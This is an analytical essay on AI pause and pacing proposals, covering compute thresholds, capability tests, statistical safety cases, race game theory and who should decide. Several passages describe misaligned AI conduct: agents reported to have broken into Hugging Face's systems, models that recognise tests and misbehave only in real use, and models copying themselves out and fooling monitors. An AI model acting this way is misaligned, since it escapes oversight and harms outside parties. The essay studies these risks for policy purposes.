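A 90-day wait would allow about four generations a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 14-day wait 26. No company produces a new frontier model every two weeks, so Anthropic's own limit would cause only a modest delay now. It would become important if AI systems started to replace themselves very quickly, which is what worries Amodei. The limit also doesn't restrict how much better each generation may be.

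Unlike the other American measures, a statutory speed limit would apply before release and inside the company. Congress would set the length of the wait, and no one would have to predict what a model could do before training it. However, inspectors would have to know when a model counted as new, which could be difficult because developers save working copies throughout a training run. They would also have to check whether staff were using the model for research during the wait. An evaluator embedded in the company could do this, but a regulator who saw only public releases could not.

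Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for legislation to change in January, when Democrats take control of the House and the Senate. Their leaders have called for an AI bill. Trump can still veto a bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

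## Would the proposed thresholds and safety tests catch the right models?

Any law that survived a veto would need a test that stops dangerous models and leaves the others alone. The proposals since 2023 compare a new model with a named one, count the FLOP used to train it, define what it must not be able to do, or require proof that it is safe. Each of these tests will sometimes stop a harmless model or allow a dangerous one. Making a test stricter usually means allowing fewer dangerous models but stopping more harmless ones.

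### A named model as the line

The 2023 letter's threshold, "more powerful than GPT-4", has an advantage over a fixed FLOP threshold. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute to reach the same abilities, so a model more powerful than GPT-4 could fall below the FLOP threshold but would still meet the letter's.

A threshold at GPT-4 also avoids a measurement problem, because it only requires someone to rank two models by ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability has no true interval scale, on which one more point always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of extra heat. That is a serious problem for a rule about the speed of progress, which has to compare the sizes of improvements.

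Even the order of models by ability is sometimes unclear, as Margaret Mitchell objected in 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into a single scale of ability. A model's place on the scale predicted its scores fairly well, but Claude models tended to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image benchmark.

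The bigger problem is that the named model becomes outdated. GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale. GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released 16 months later, scores 1.66, and GPT-5 scores 2.65. If a government adopted the letter's limit now, it would forbid new models much weaker than the ones people use every day. That would do little for safety unless GPT-4 was close to the dangerous level, which is hard to believe after more than three years of experience with it. The government could name a newer model, but if it did that after every release, the companies would in effect be setting the limit.

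### How fast a FLOP line decays

A FLOP threshold has the opposite weakness, because the number stays the same while the ability it buys keeps growing. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, a run that once took F operations takes F/g^t after t years. Ho and colleagues estimate that g is about six. What took 10^25 FLOP in early 2023 therefore takes, three and a half years later:

10^25 / 6^3.5 ≈ 2 × 10^22 FLOP

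By the same arithmetic, a company that trained a model right up to a limit of 10^25 FLOP in mid-2026 would get one as capable as a model trained with about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in early 2023, which is some 240 times the estimated training compute of GPT-4.

The estimate of six is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. The models in each family differ in size but share a training method, so the differences between them show how much ability extra computation buys. The researchers then attributed the rest of the yearly improvement in leading models to better algorithms. If S is a model's score, F its training FLOP and b the quality of its algorithms, they assume that:

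S = k × ln F + b

The three families gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the yearly gain is a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. Using only the Llama 2 family gives a gain of four, and using only the Llama 3.1 family gives 20. The full range is from one (no gain) to 50. For the models with the best algorithms, rather than the most capable ones, the central estimate was nine, with a range from three to 40.

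The table shows what these rates imply for a training run that took 10^25 FLOP in early 2023. The last column assumes 16 H100 chips running at the speed that Scher and colleagues assume. That is the largest cluster that could go undeclared under the two MIRI treaty drafts.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed three and a half years later | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 | 20 years |
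| Threefold (the rate Scher and colleagues cite) | 2 × 10^23 | 5 months |
| Sixfold | 2 × 10^22 | 2 weeks |
| Ninefold | 5 × 10^21 | 3 days |
| Fiftyfold | 10^19 | 12 minutes |

The first row isn't credible because DeepSeek-V3 outperformed GPT-4 with about a seventh of the estimated computation, so there has been some gain in efficiency. The last row isn't credible either, since it would be astonishing if anyone could train a GPT-4 in 12 minutes on 16 chips. The rows in between are harder to dismiss, but Ho and colleagues warn that the rate of gain may depend on the size of the run and might be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. If so, the table exaggerates what small clusters can do.

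Developers can also get around the FLOP count through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The new model can be much better than its own FLOP count suggests, because that count leaves out the computation used to train the stronger model. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason. A regulator could add the stronger model's FLOP to the total, but would first have to find out where the training data came from.

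A compute threshold also needs to define how operations are counted. AI chips can multiply numbers stored in 16 bits or, faster but less precisely, in 8. Without a rule for counting these operations, two regulators could get different totals for the same run. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* counts them both as performed and after conversion to 16-bit operations, then uses the higher total.

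### The models below California's line

Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that on December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set performance records. California's SB 53 and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, so some of the year's best models were below them.

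SB 53 partly avoids the problem because it also regulates developers. According to the National Law Review, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or started to train, a single model with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the strictest duties apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million a year. But the law would not cover a company that never trained a model above that threshold, even if its models were as good as Anthropic's.

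State officials said that the summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet the reporting threshold in California's first AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's supporters might have expected it to cover the attack.

In the online discussion *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for most international agreements that rely on verifying computation. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much computation the dangerous abilities require. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's larger Fable 5 took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that newer methods are about three times as efficient. On those guesses, matching Fable 5 would still take about 10^26 FLOP.

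Nesov's reply is right up to a point. It doesn't matter that a FLOP threshold weakens over time if the models that fall below it are harmless, and a copy of GPT-4 trained with less compute is no more dangerous than the original. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would also still have stopped a run of 10^26. But that margin shrinks. If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold a year, one that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^25 in about 15 months and 10^24 in about two and a half years. If Fable 5's abilities are already dangerous, even the MIRI limit would fail by mid-2029 unless somebody lowered it or slowed the research that makes training more efficient.

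### What it costs to lower the line

The usual answer is to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the definition of a frontier model, and its first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The legislature then has to act on them. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a threshold would have to halve about every four and a half months to keep up, so a yearly review followed by a few months of lawmaking would always be well behind. Under the treaty drafts, by contrast, the director-general can change a threshold immediately.

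Speed doesn't remove the cost, though, because a lower line brings more ordinary computing under control. Under the MIRI drafts, the largest undeclared cluster would need about two years to reach the training limit. To keep that margin while the limit fell sixfold a year, governments would have to reduce the permitted cluster at the same rate:

| Years after the treaty | Largest undeclared cluster, sixfold yearly gain | Largest undeclared cluster, threefold yearly gain |
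|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100s | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.2 |

A good gaming graphics card is very roughly a fifth as fast as an H100. Inspectors would be registering gaming computers after about two and a half years at the sixfold rate, or about four years at the threefold rate. Long before that, they would have to watch university departments, hospitals and small companies, few of which would be doing anything dangerous.

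Governments could accept a smaller margin and leave small clusters alone for longer, or slow the decay by restricting research, as both drafts do.

### Judging ability before a model exists

A definition based on capability would avoid the decay, but regulators would have to apply it before there was a model to test. Developers can make forecasts by training a series of small models and extrapolating.

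Pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token of text it hasn't seen, is the easiest property of a model to forecast. A loss of L corresponds to a "perplexity" of e^L, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. Loss falls quite smoothly as training runs get larger. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

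In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies pace themselves by adopting common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached an agreed milestone. Such limits would be better than a FLOP threshold in one respect, because loss already reflects improvements in pretraining algorithms.

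But pretraining loss does not depend at all on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for solving problems, writing working code or behaving well. Kaplan (2026) makes this point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response to Pachocki. According to Kaplan's figures, as reported by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3, but scored 137 against o3's 149. The scores come from tests with different settings, so small differences may not mean much, but a rule based on loss would rank GPT-4.5 above o3 despite its lower score. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which might make models harder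 to align.

Pretraining loss has recently been falling much faster than its earlier trend. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines OpenAI's figures for 13 models, which the company measured on code from its own codebase. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. At the new rate, nine months produce a larger drop than five years did at the old one. A regulator who extrapolated from the older models in January would have badly underestimated the drop by autumn. Scores on measures of ability did not accelerate to the same degree, and researchers don't yet agree on why.

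Forecasts of ability can also miss in other ways. Ho and colleagues found that extending the trend in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the following year's models, probably because companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributes it to these reasoning models. A forecast from smaller models can't include new methods like this, since nobody has applied them to the smaller models yet.

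### Testing during the run

A regulator could avoid relying on a forecast by letting a training run begin and testing its checkpoints, the working copies that developers save during training, as the MIRI drafts propose. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, recommends a similar approach, with independent testing throughout training and a power to order an emergency shutdown.

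A checkpoint taken halfway through pretraining should be fairly close in ability to the model at the end of that stage, because ability rises with the logarithm of computation. In Ho and colleagues' formula, doubling a run's FLOP adds k × ln 2, or about 0.12 points, roughly a fifth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. In practice the checkpoint may look weaker, because developers usually leave some of the adjustments that improve a model until the last part of the run.

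A checkpoint from pretraining is also hard to test, because it only continues text and hasn't learned to follow instructions or work through a problem. To find out what it could do after further training, evaluators would have to train a copy themselves, at considerable cost, and they might do it less well than the developer. Otherwise they have to wait for reinforcement learning, when abilities can rise quickly between tests. A checkpoint that fails a test already exists, so stopping training then may be too late to prevent its theft or escape.

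Testing for one dangerous ability at a time, such as breaking into a computer network or improving the code that trains AI models, is more practical than drawing up the list of domains that a definition such as "beats humans in most domains" requires. But somebody still has to decide what the results mean, and the tests have to keep up with the models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Once a model solves nearly everything in a test, the test can no longer distinguish a good research assistant from one that could replace the researchers.

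A sudden change in the pace of progress could also serve as an alarm. Ho and colleagues simulated a doubling of the pace to see whether their scale would detect it. It usually did within two or three months, but the method also raised a false alarm in 38 percent of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. They recommend using it to decide what to investigate, which seems right, since a treaty that halted training on this signal alone would often do so when progress had not sped up.

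### What would count as proof?

The remaining proposals require evidence that a model is safe instead of defining what would make it dangerous. They differ mainly in how much doubt they allow. The 2023 letter required safety "beyond a reasonable doubt", and PauseAI wants a guarantee. Some of the conditional proposals take as their model nuclear regulators, who set a numerical limit on risk.

How much doubt is reasonable depends on the cost of each error. Suppose that a model brings a benefit B if it is safe and causes a loss L if it isn't, and that the probability of the loss is r. Allowing it makes sense only if (1 − r) × B is greater than r × L, or:

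r < B / (B + L)

William Blackstone, the 18th-century English jurist, thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a court should convict when the chance of innocence is below one in 11. Similarly, if an AI disaster would be ten times as bad as losing a model's benefits, the model could be allowed with about a 9 percent chance of causing one. If the disaster would be 10,000 times as bad, the permitted risk falls to about one in 10,000. Anyone applying "beyond a reasonable doubt" to AI would therefore need some idea of how bad the worst outcome is. Yudkowsky, who expects human extinction, and a company that expects at most a serious accident would calculate very different limits from the same evidence.

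A guarantee means r = 0, which no finite amount of testing can show. Even a mathematical proof would hold only if its assumptions about the computer, the users and the rest of the world were true.

A numerical limit at least gives the developer a target and makes it possible to calculate how much testing would be enough.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a regulator wants fewer than one dangerous failure in 10,000 tasks, and that a model completes n test tasks without any. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^n. The regulator can reject, with 95 percent confidence, any failure rate that would make the clean record less than 5 percent likely. The borderline is where:

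(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the solution for small p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A hundred trials without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 3 percent. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 with one failure.

By the rule of three, 30,000 trials without a failure show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 tasks. A developer can run that many short tasks automatically in a day, but the standard is weak for a popular model. If people gave the model ten million tasks a day, it could meet the standard and still fail almost 1,000 times a day. The American nuclear target of one in 10,000 covers a reactor's whole year of operation rather than a single task. A model that performs a billion tasks a year would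 need a failure rate below 10^−13 per task to keep its chance of any catastrophic failure in a year below one in 10,000. Showing that would take 30 trillion trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand versions of the same question may provide little more evidence than one. Criminals and hostile governments will search for the inputs that make a model fail, which a random test will probably miss. Some models can tell a test from real use. If a model misbehaves only when it has access to real money or a real power grid, even a long clean record in a simulation gives no information about that failure. The developer also has to restart the count after training a new version.

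### What a structured argument adds

Nuclear engineers have the same problem. The world's power reactors have operated for only about 20,000 reactor-years, and at least five have suffered serious core damage, so engineers cannot use the industry's record to show that a new design meets the target. They instead work out the sequences of failures that could lead to core damage, such as a broken pipe followed by the loss of the backup pumps, and estimate the probability of each step from tests and experience.

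A safety case for AI, the structured argument that Scholefield and colleagues would let safety institutes require, could work in a similar way. A developer might argue that a model will try to copy itself out of the company's systems on fewer than one task in 100, that the security controls will fail to stop fewer than one attempt in ten, and that the monitors will miss fewer than one in ten of the attempts that get through. Multiplied together:

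1/100 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/10,000

By the rule of three, these claims take about 300, 30 and 30 clean trials, or 360 in all instead of 30,000. But each claim could be wrong 5 percent of the time, so confidence could fall from 95 percent for each claim to as low as 85 percent for all three together. Testers can also produce the rare event on purpose, for example by instructing a model to attack the controls, instead of waiting for an unprompted attack.

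Multiplying the figures is the weak step because it assumes that the last one holds for the attempts that got past the controls. A model skilled enough to get past the controls may also be skilled enough to fool the monitors. In the worst case, the monitors would catch none of these attempts, and the risk would be one in 1,000. The three sets of trials would give the same results either way, so a reviewer would have to examine how the safeguards work and whether one cause could defeat them all, much as one tsunami flooded most of Fukushima's backup generators in 2011.

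A safety case therefore still depends on judgment, but it shows the reviewer where judgment was used. It can also combine measures that are inadequate alone. Radar Digital reports that Anthropic wants companies' pace to depend on a combination of a finished model's abilities, its capacity to escape monitoring, and how much of the work on new systems AI is doing, with independent evaluators who have access inside the laboratories. Most of that evidence becomes available only once a model exists. Before training, a safety case would have to rely on forecasts and the strength of the safeguards, and the developer would have to allow for the new model being considerably more capable than expected.

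The table compares the errors that each criterion is likely to make.

| Criterion | Models wrongly stopped | Models wrongly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Named model, such as GPT-4 | Almost every new general-purpose model, once the frontier has moved on | Models weaker overall but dangerous in one area; existing models with powerful new tools |
| Fixed FLOP threshold | Large models for harmless uses, such as forecasting the weather | Models trained with better algorithms or distilled from stronger ones |
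| FLOP threshold lowered every year | Small runs by universities, companies and eventually individuals | Secret runs on hardware too common to monitor |
| Ability forecast before training | Models that would have turned out weaker than forecast | Models improved by new methods or by reinforcement learning; models whose developers kept the forecast low |
| Ability tested during training | Models that do well on alarming tests but could do little harm in practice | Models that hide an ability or gain it after the last test |
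| Safety beyond a reasonable doubt | Most frontier models, if the judge is cautious | Models with a risk of several percent, if the judge borrows the standard of a criminal court |
| Guarantee of safety | Every frontier model at present | Very few, unless officials accept a weaker assurance as a guarantee |
| Numerical risk limit | Safe models whose developers can't gather enough evidence | Models that fail only outside tests, or whose safeguards all fail together |

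## Should states decide, or the companies?

Whichever test a law adopts, somebody has to apply it, and a company and a government may read the same evidence differently. The proposals since 2023 disagree about the test, but most of them give similar reasons for taking the decision away from the companies:

1. The risk from a more capable model falls mostly on people who have no say in the company that builds it.
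2. The company profits from going ahead.
3. No company can stop alone without losing to its rivals.
4. Only a state can bind all the companies at once.

Supporters therefore argue that states should decide, and at least one company agrees in principle. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), OpenAI wrote in a June 2, 2026, policy document that elected governments, not any single company or interest group, should determine the pace and rules of AI development.

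### Who bears the risk, and who gains?

Premise 1 is clearly true of smaller accidents. For example, Hugging Face had no say in the tests that led OpenAI's agents to break into its systems. The premise needs more care for human extinction, because the company's own staff would die too. But they also stand to gain more than other people if all goes well. If extinction is a loss of 90 for anyone, and success is worth 10 to the head of the company and 1 to an ordinary member of the public, they should accept different risks. The break-even risk is B / (B + L), where B is the benefit and L is the loss, which gives up to 10 percent for the head of the company and only about 1 percent for the member of the public.

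Binder (2021) similarly concluded in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish people who valued their own survival should be willing to take a larger risk.

The usual remedy for a company that endangers outsiders is to make it pay for the harm. That works as long as the company can afford the damages and somebody survives to sue, so Premise 1 is strongest for disasters that liability law can't remedy. But the premise doesn't show that companies always take too much risk. Outsiders also share the benefits, and a company that helped cure a disease would collect only part of the cure's value, so it might be more cautious than the public would like.

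Premise 2 is almost certainly true of the companies. Anthropic raised $65 billion in the spring of 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion, as Fudan University notes, and went public in November. The premise is partly true of states too, because a government that halted training could shrink its voters' pensions. In July, Axios reported that roughly 40 percent of the US stock market depended on hopes for AI, and that a third of American wealth, a record, depended on the same shares.

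### A game between two labs

Premise 3 is false if taken literally. Altman said that the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause model training, and Anthropic has delayed a training run by at least six weeks. A company that is ahead can use its lead to take precautions, but Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts that lead at a few months. The premise is more plausible if it means that no company can stop for long.

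A simple game shows why. Two labs each choose whether to build superintelligence or stop. A lab that wins the race and keeps control of its AI gains 10, and its rival loses 10. If the winner loses control, both labs lose 90. If both build, each is equally likely to win. If neither builds, neither gains or loses anything. The game's structure comes from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher.

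Suppose the chance of losing control is 5 percent. A lab that builds alone has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| Risk of 5 percent | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −14, 5 |
| **A builds** | 5, −14 | −4.5, −4.5 |

Whatever B does, A does better by building, and the same is true of B. Both therefore build and end up with −4.5, although both would have preferred to stop together. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At a risk of 20 percent, the game changes:

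| Risk of 20 percent | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0, 0 | −26, −10 |
| **A builds** | −10, −26 | −18, −18 |

A now does best by stopping if B stops, because even winning the race isn't worth the danger, but A still prefers to build if B builds. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. The game becomes a stag hunt at a risk of 10 percent, which is again B / (B + L). If losing control were 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold would be 1 percent.

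Stopping alone is the worst outcome for a lab in both tables, so premise 3 holds in both games. But the labs need different things from a state in each. In the stag hunt, an agreement can last without punishment if each lab can check that the other has stopped. In the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to make building unattractive. A fine of 6 would reduce the lone builder's payoff from 5 to −1, but a lab would still build if it expected its rival to build. Only a fine above 9.5 would make stopping the better choice whatever the rival did.

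The labs may also disagree about the risk. If A believes it is 5 percent, A will build regardless. B may believe it is 20 percent, but if B knows what A thinks, B will build too, since it expects −18 from building and −26 from holding back. One lab with a low estimate is therefore enough to start the race. Such disagreement is a real possibility, because Amodei and Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 percent or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero".

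On the other hand, the tables assume that racing is no more dangerous than building alone, which is hard to believe. If the risk were 12 percent for a lab building alone and 25 percent in a race, a lab that stopped while its rival built would have an expected payoff of −19.6, compared with −22.5 if it built too. Stopping would be its better choice whatever the rival did.

Real companies can also watch each other and change course. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research progresses at a steady, slower speed. Once the leading firm gets ahead of safety, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms race when the danger is low and slow down without government intervention when it is high. In between, they might do either.

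Let a be the yearly rate at which both firms' profits grow if they race side by side, g the speed of safety research as a fraction of racing speed, and h the effective yearly hazard of racing, roughly the chance of disaster. Starting level with each other and with safety research, the firms do at least as well by keeping pace with it as by racing only if:

h ≥ (1 − g) × a

If racing raises profits by 10 percent a year and safety research moves at half the racing speed, the yearly chance of disaster, h, must be at least 5 percent before two firms that care only about profit would choose not to race. They would still race at 4 percent, which most of the public would surely find too high. This difference between the risks that firms and the public would accept is a better argument for state authority than the claim that companies can never restrain themselves.

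Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their newest models for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Companies routinely use models internally before releasing them. A state could therefore help by requiring companies to disclose these models, without deciding which models may exist.

### The same game between two states

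The same payoff tables apply if A and B are the United States and China, competing for military and economic supremacy instead of profit. A government that stops its own companies while the other country builds gets the worst payoff, just as a lab that pauses alone does. This explains why proposals keep turning to higher levels of authority. The 2023 letter asked the laboratories to pause and named governments as the fallback, and those who doubted that one government could stop alone asked for a treaty.

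No authority above the states can impose the fine. The Internet Governance Project, a group that studies digital policy, argues that every state would have a strong incentive to defect from a moratorium, and that the others could not enforce it against a large enough power. Premise 4 is therefore true only within a country's borders. Between countries, a halt can last only if it is a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, or if members threaten one another, as the MIRI drafts provide.

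Some writers think the states are stuck in the prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that a state months behind could stay behind permanently, so any arms control would be very unstable. Hunter Ash argues that nuclear deterrence doesn't carry over to AI, because a country can retaliate after a nuclear strike but not after a rival's superintelligence has taken over. He thinks deterrence would fail unless the chance of doom were well above 50 percent. In the game above, that threshold is correct only if losing control is no worse than winning is good.

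Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when a moratorium would serve each state's own interest. They set the value of winning safely at 1 and call the cost of losing control C. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when:

C ≥ W / (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−(1 − s)/u)) × p − 1

Here W is the share of the prize that the loser misses, s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, u is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and p is the chance that the rival wins if both states make the same choice. Roussel and colleagues set s at 0.85, which means a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), uncertainty is moderate (u = 0.2) and the states are equal (p = 0.5), the threshold is about 0.76. A second formula gives the cost at which a state should pause even if its rival races, which is about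 2.2 for the same values. The table gives the results for equal states and for a leader with a 73 percent chance of winning.

| Cost of losing control (winning safely = 1) | Equal states | One state ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Both race | Both race |
| 1 | Both pause if each trusts the other to, otherwise both race | The leader pauses and the other races |
| 2 | Both pause if each trusts the other to, otherwise both race | Both pause |
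| 3 | Both pause | Both pause |

The second row is awkward for American supporters of a pause. A country that is ahead has time to be careful, but its caution gives the other country a chance to catch up.

The results look encouraging, since human extinction is surely more than three times as bad as winning is good. But the model favors pausing by assuming that a state that pauses while an equal rival races still wins about a third of the time. That is reasonable for a state that is merely being careful, but not for one that has stopped training. If a state that paused alone had no chance of winning, it would always race when its rival did, and a mutual pause between equals would be stable only when C was above about 2.3. Two of the seven researchers also work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

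Others have reached similar conclusions with different models. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the problem as one of trust. They argue that if superintelligence would give one country a decisive military advantage, racing for it would invite war as well as loss of control. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) are less hopeful in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They find that countries will probably speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When it doesn't, cooperation is more stable, but countries may still speed up. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

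All of this depends on what leaders believe the risk is, not on the true risk. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that they treat each state as a single rational actor, whereas an American president faces an election every four years. If a president believes the risk is 5 percent or that the next election matters more, the calculation for the country as a whole won't restrain him.

### Would states decide any better?

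The four premises give reasons to distrust the companies' judgment, but they don't show that governments would do better. The argument needs that as a fifth premise, which most critics attack.

One objection to letting states decide is that governments lack expertise and speed. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that some technology leaders resent the idea that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Amodei, who wants more regulation, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the giant talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. But aviation and drug regulators also know less than the companies they supervise. They require companies to supply the evidence, and they employ people who can judge it. Knowing how a model works doesn't qualify anyone to decide how much danger other people should accept.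 The objection about speed is harder to answer, because a slow regulator delays useful models if training must wait for approval and lets dangerous ones through if it needn't.

States are also competing in the AI race, and they want the models for defense. In one dispute, the company wanted more limits than the state did. Fudan University describes how the US Defense Department asked Anthropic to drop its ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. On February 27, 2026, the president told federal agencies to suspend use of Anthropic's technology, and the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. On May 1, the department announced agreements with eight other companies to run their AI on its classified networks.

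The best reply is that governments have sometimes limited weapons they badly wanted. In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of nuclear missiles while they still feared each other. Fudan's researchers point out that such treaties covered technology that changed slowly, whereas AI companies update their models within weeks or months. A pause that exempted the military would not answer the objection. Bostrom warns that such a pause could push AI work from civilian companies into secret programs, with more emphasis on destructive uses and less public oversight.

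Governments could also abuse the power to decide which models may exist. The Internet Governance Project recalls that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong encryption from civilians, partly to protect its own ability to spy. It adds that a global pause, if it worked at all, would require surveillance and control of computing worldwide. In June 2026, less than four months after the order to stop using Anthropic's technology, the Commerce Department restricted two of the company's newest models. Fudan's researchers don't claim that the two decisions were connected, but a company in that position might well hesitate to criticize officials who could also forbid its next training run.

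Published criteria, a right of appeal and independent courts would reduce this danger, though less so where national security keeps the evidence secret. The alternative to state authority leaves the same power with a few executives whom voters cannot remove. How much surveillance a pause needs depends on its threshold. Monitoring a few hundred large data centers would be similar to inspecting chemical plants, but a threshold low enough to cover gaming computers would require much more surveillance.

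A treaty could also leave a few states deciding for everyone. China has called the American companies' slowdown proposals a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Countries with no frontier companies have a different complaint, which repeats premise 1. A Kenyan has no more say in the US government than in OpenAI. The United States and China together have about a fifth of the world's people, and the Chinese don't elect their government. Supporters of a treaty can reply that companies in the same two countries make most of these decisions now, so a treaty would at least not leave the decision to fewer countries. That is a weak defense of a permanent arrangement, but a stronger one of an emergency halt that other countries could join with a real vote.

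The remaining objection concerns the companies' motives. Anthropic filed confidentially to go public on June 1, 2026, three days before publishing its post about an option to pause. Fudan University suggests that a reputation for safety helps to justify a high valuation, and that the figures behind Anthropic's warning of danger also advertised its technical lead. On June 9, the company released two new models. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, asked whether it wanted to freeze the competition while it was ahead or slow others so it could catch its breath. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused it of seeking rules that would suppress cheaper open-source rivals. The Internet Governance Project worries instead that Anthropic's warnings encourage the US government to treat AI as a weapon in its competition with China.

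Fudan's criticism somewhat overstates the June post by presenting it as a call for competitors to stop, since Anthropic asked only for the ability to slow down or pause. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show whether the danger is real. Many of those who asked for a pause in 2023 had no shares to sell. A better way to judge a company's proposal is to ask whom it would bind. Self-interest is a much more plausible explanation for a rule that mainly adds paperwork for small competitors than for one that stops the leader's next training run. If companies do use the language of safety to protect their lead, that is also a reason not to let them write the test.

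### What would a year's delay cost?

Daniel Castro, president of ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, disputes that stopping is the safe choice. In his response to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, he said that AI's benefits to medicine, science and household budgets are already tangible, while many of the worst risks remain speculative. He also thinks China would not stop, so the ban would give up the benefits without removing the danger.

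Bostrom makes the most radical version of this case. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that remained under control could prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and aging. He therefore compares developing it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette. He assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left, and that success would raise this to 1,400 years by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. On these assumptions, if the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would increase life expectancy at any risk of extinction below about 97 percent.

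The more useful question is how much safer a delay must make the launch. With 40 years left on average, about 2.5 percent of people die in a year of waiting. If p₀ is the risk of extinction from launching today and p₁ the risk a year from now, waiting increases life expectancy when:

0.975 × (1 − p₁) × 1,400 + 1 > (1 − p₀) × 1,400

The 1 on the left is the year that people live through while they wait.

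| Risk if launched today | Risk a year later must be below | Reduction needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 48.8 percent | 1.2 |
| 20 percent | 18.0 percent | 2.0 |
| 10 percent | 7.8 percent | 2.2 |
| 5 percent | 2.6 percent | 2.4 |
| 2 percent | Impossible | More than the whole risk |

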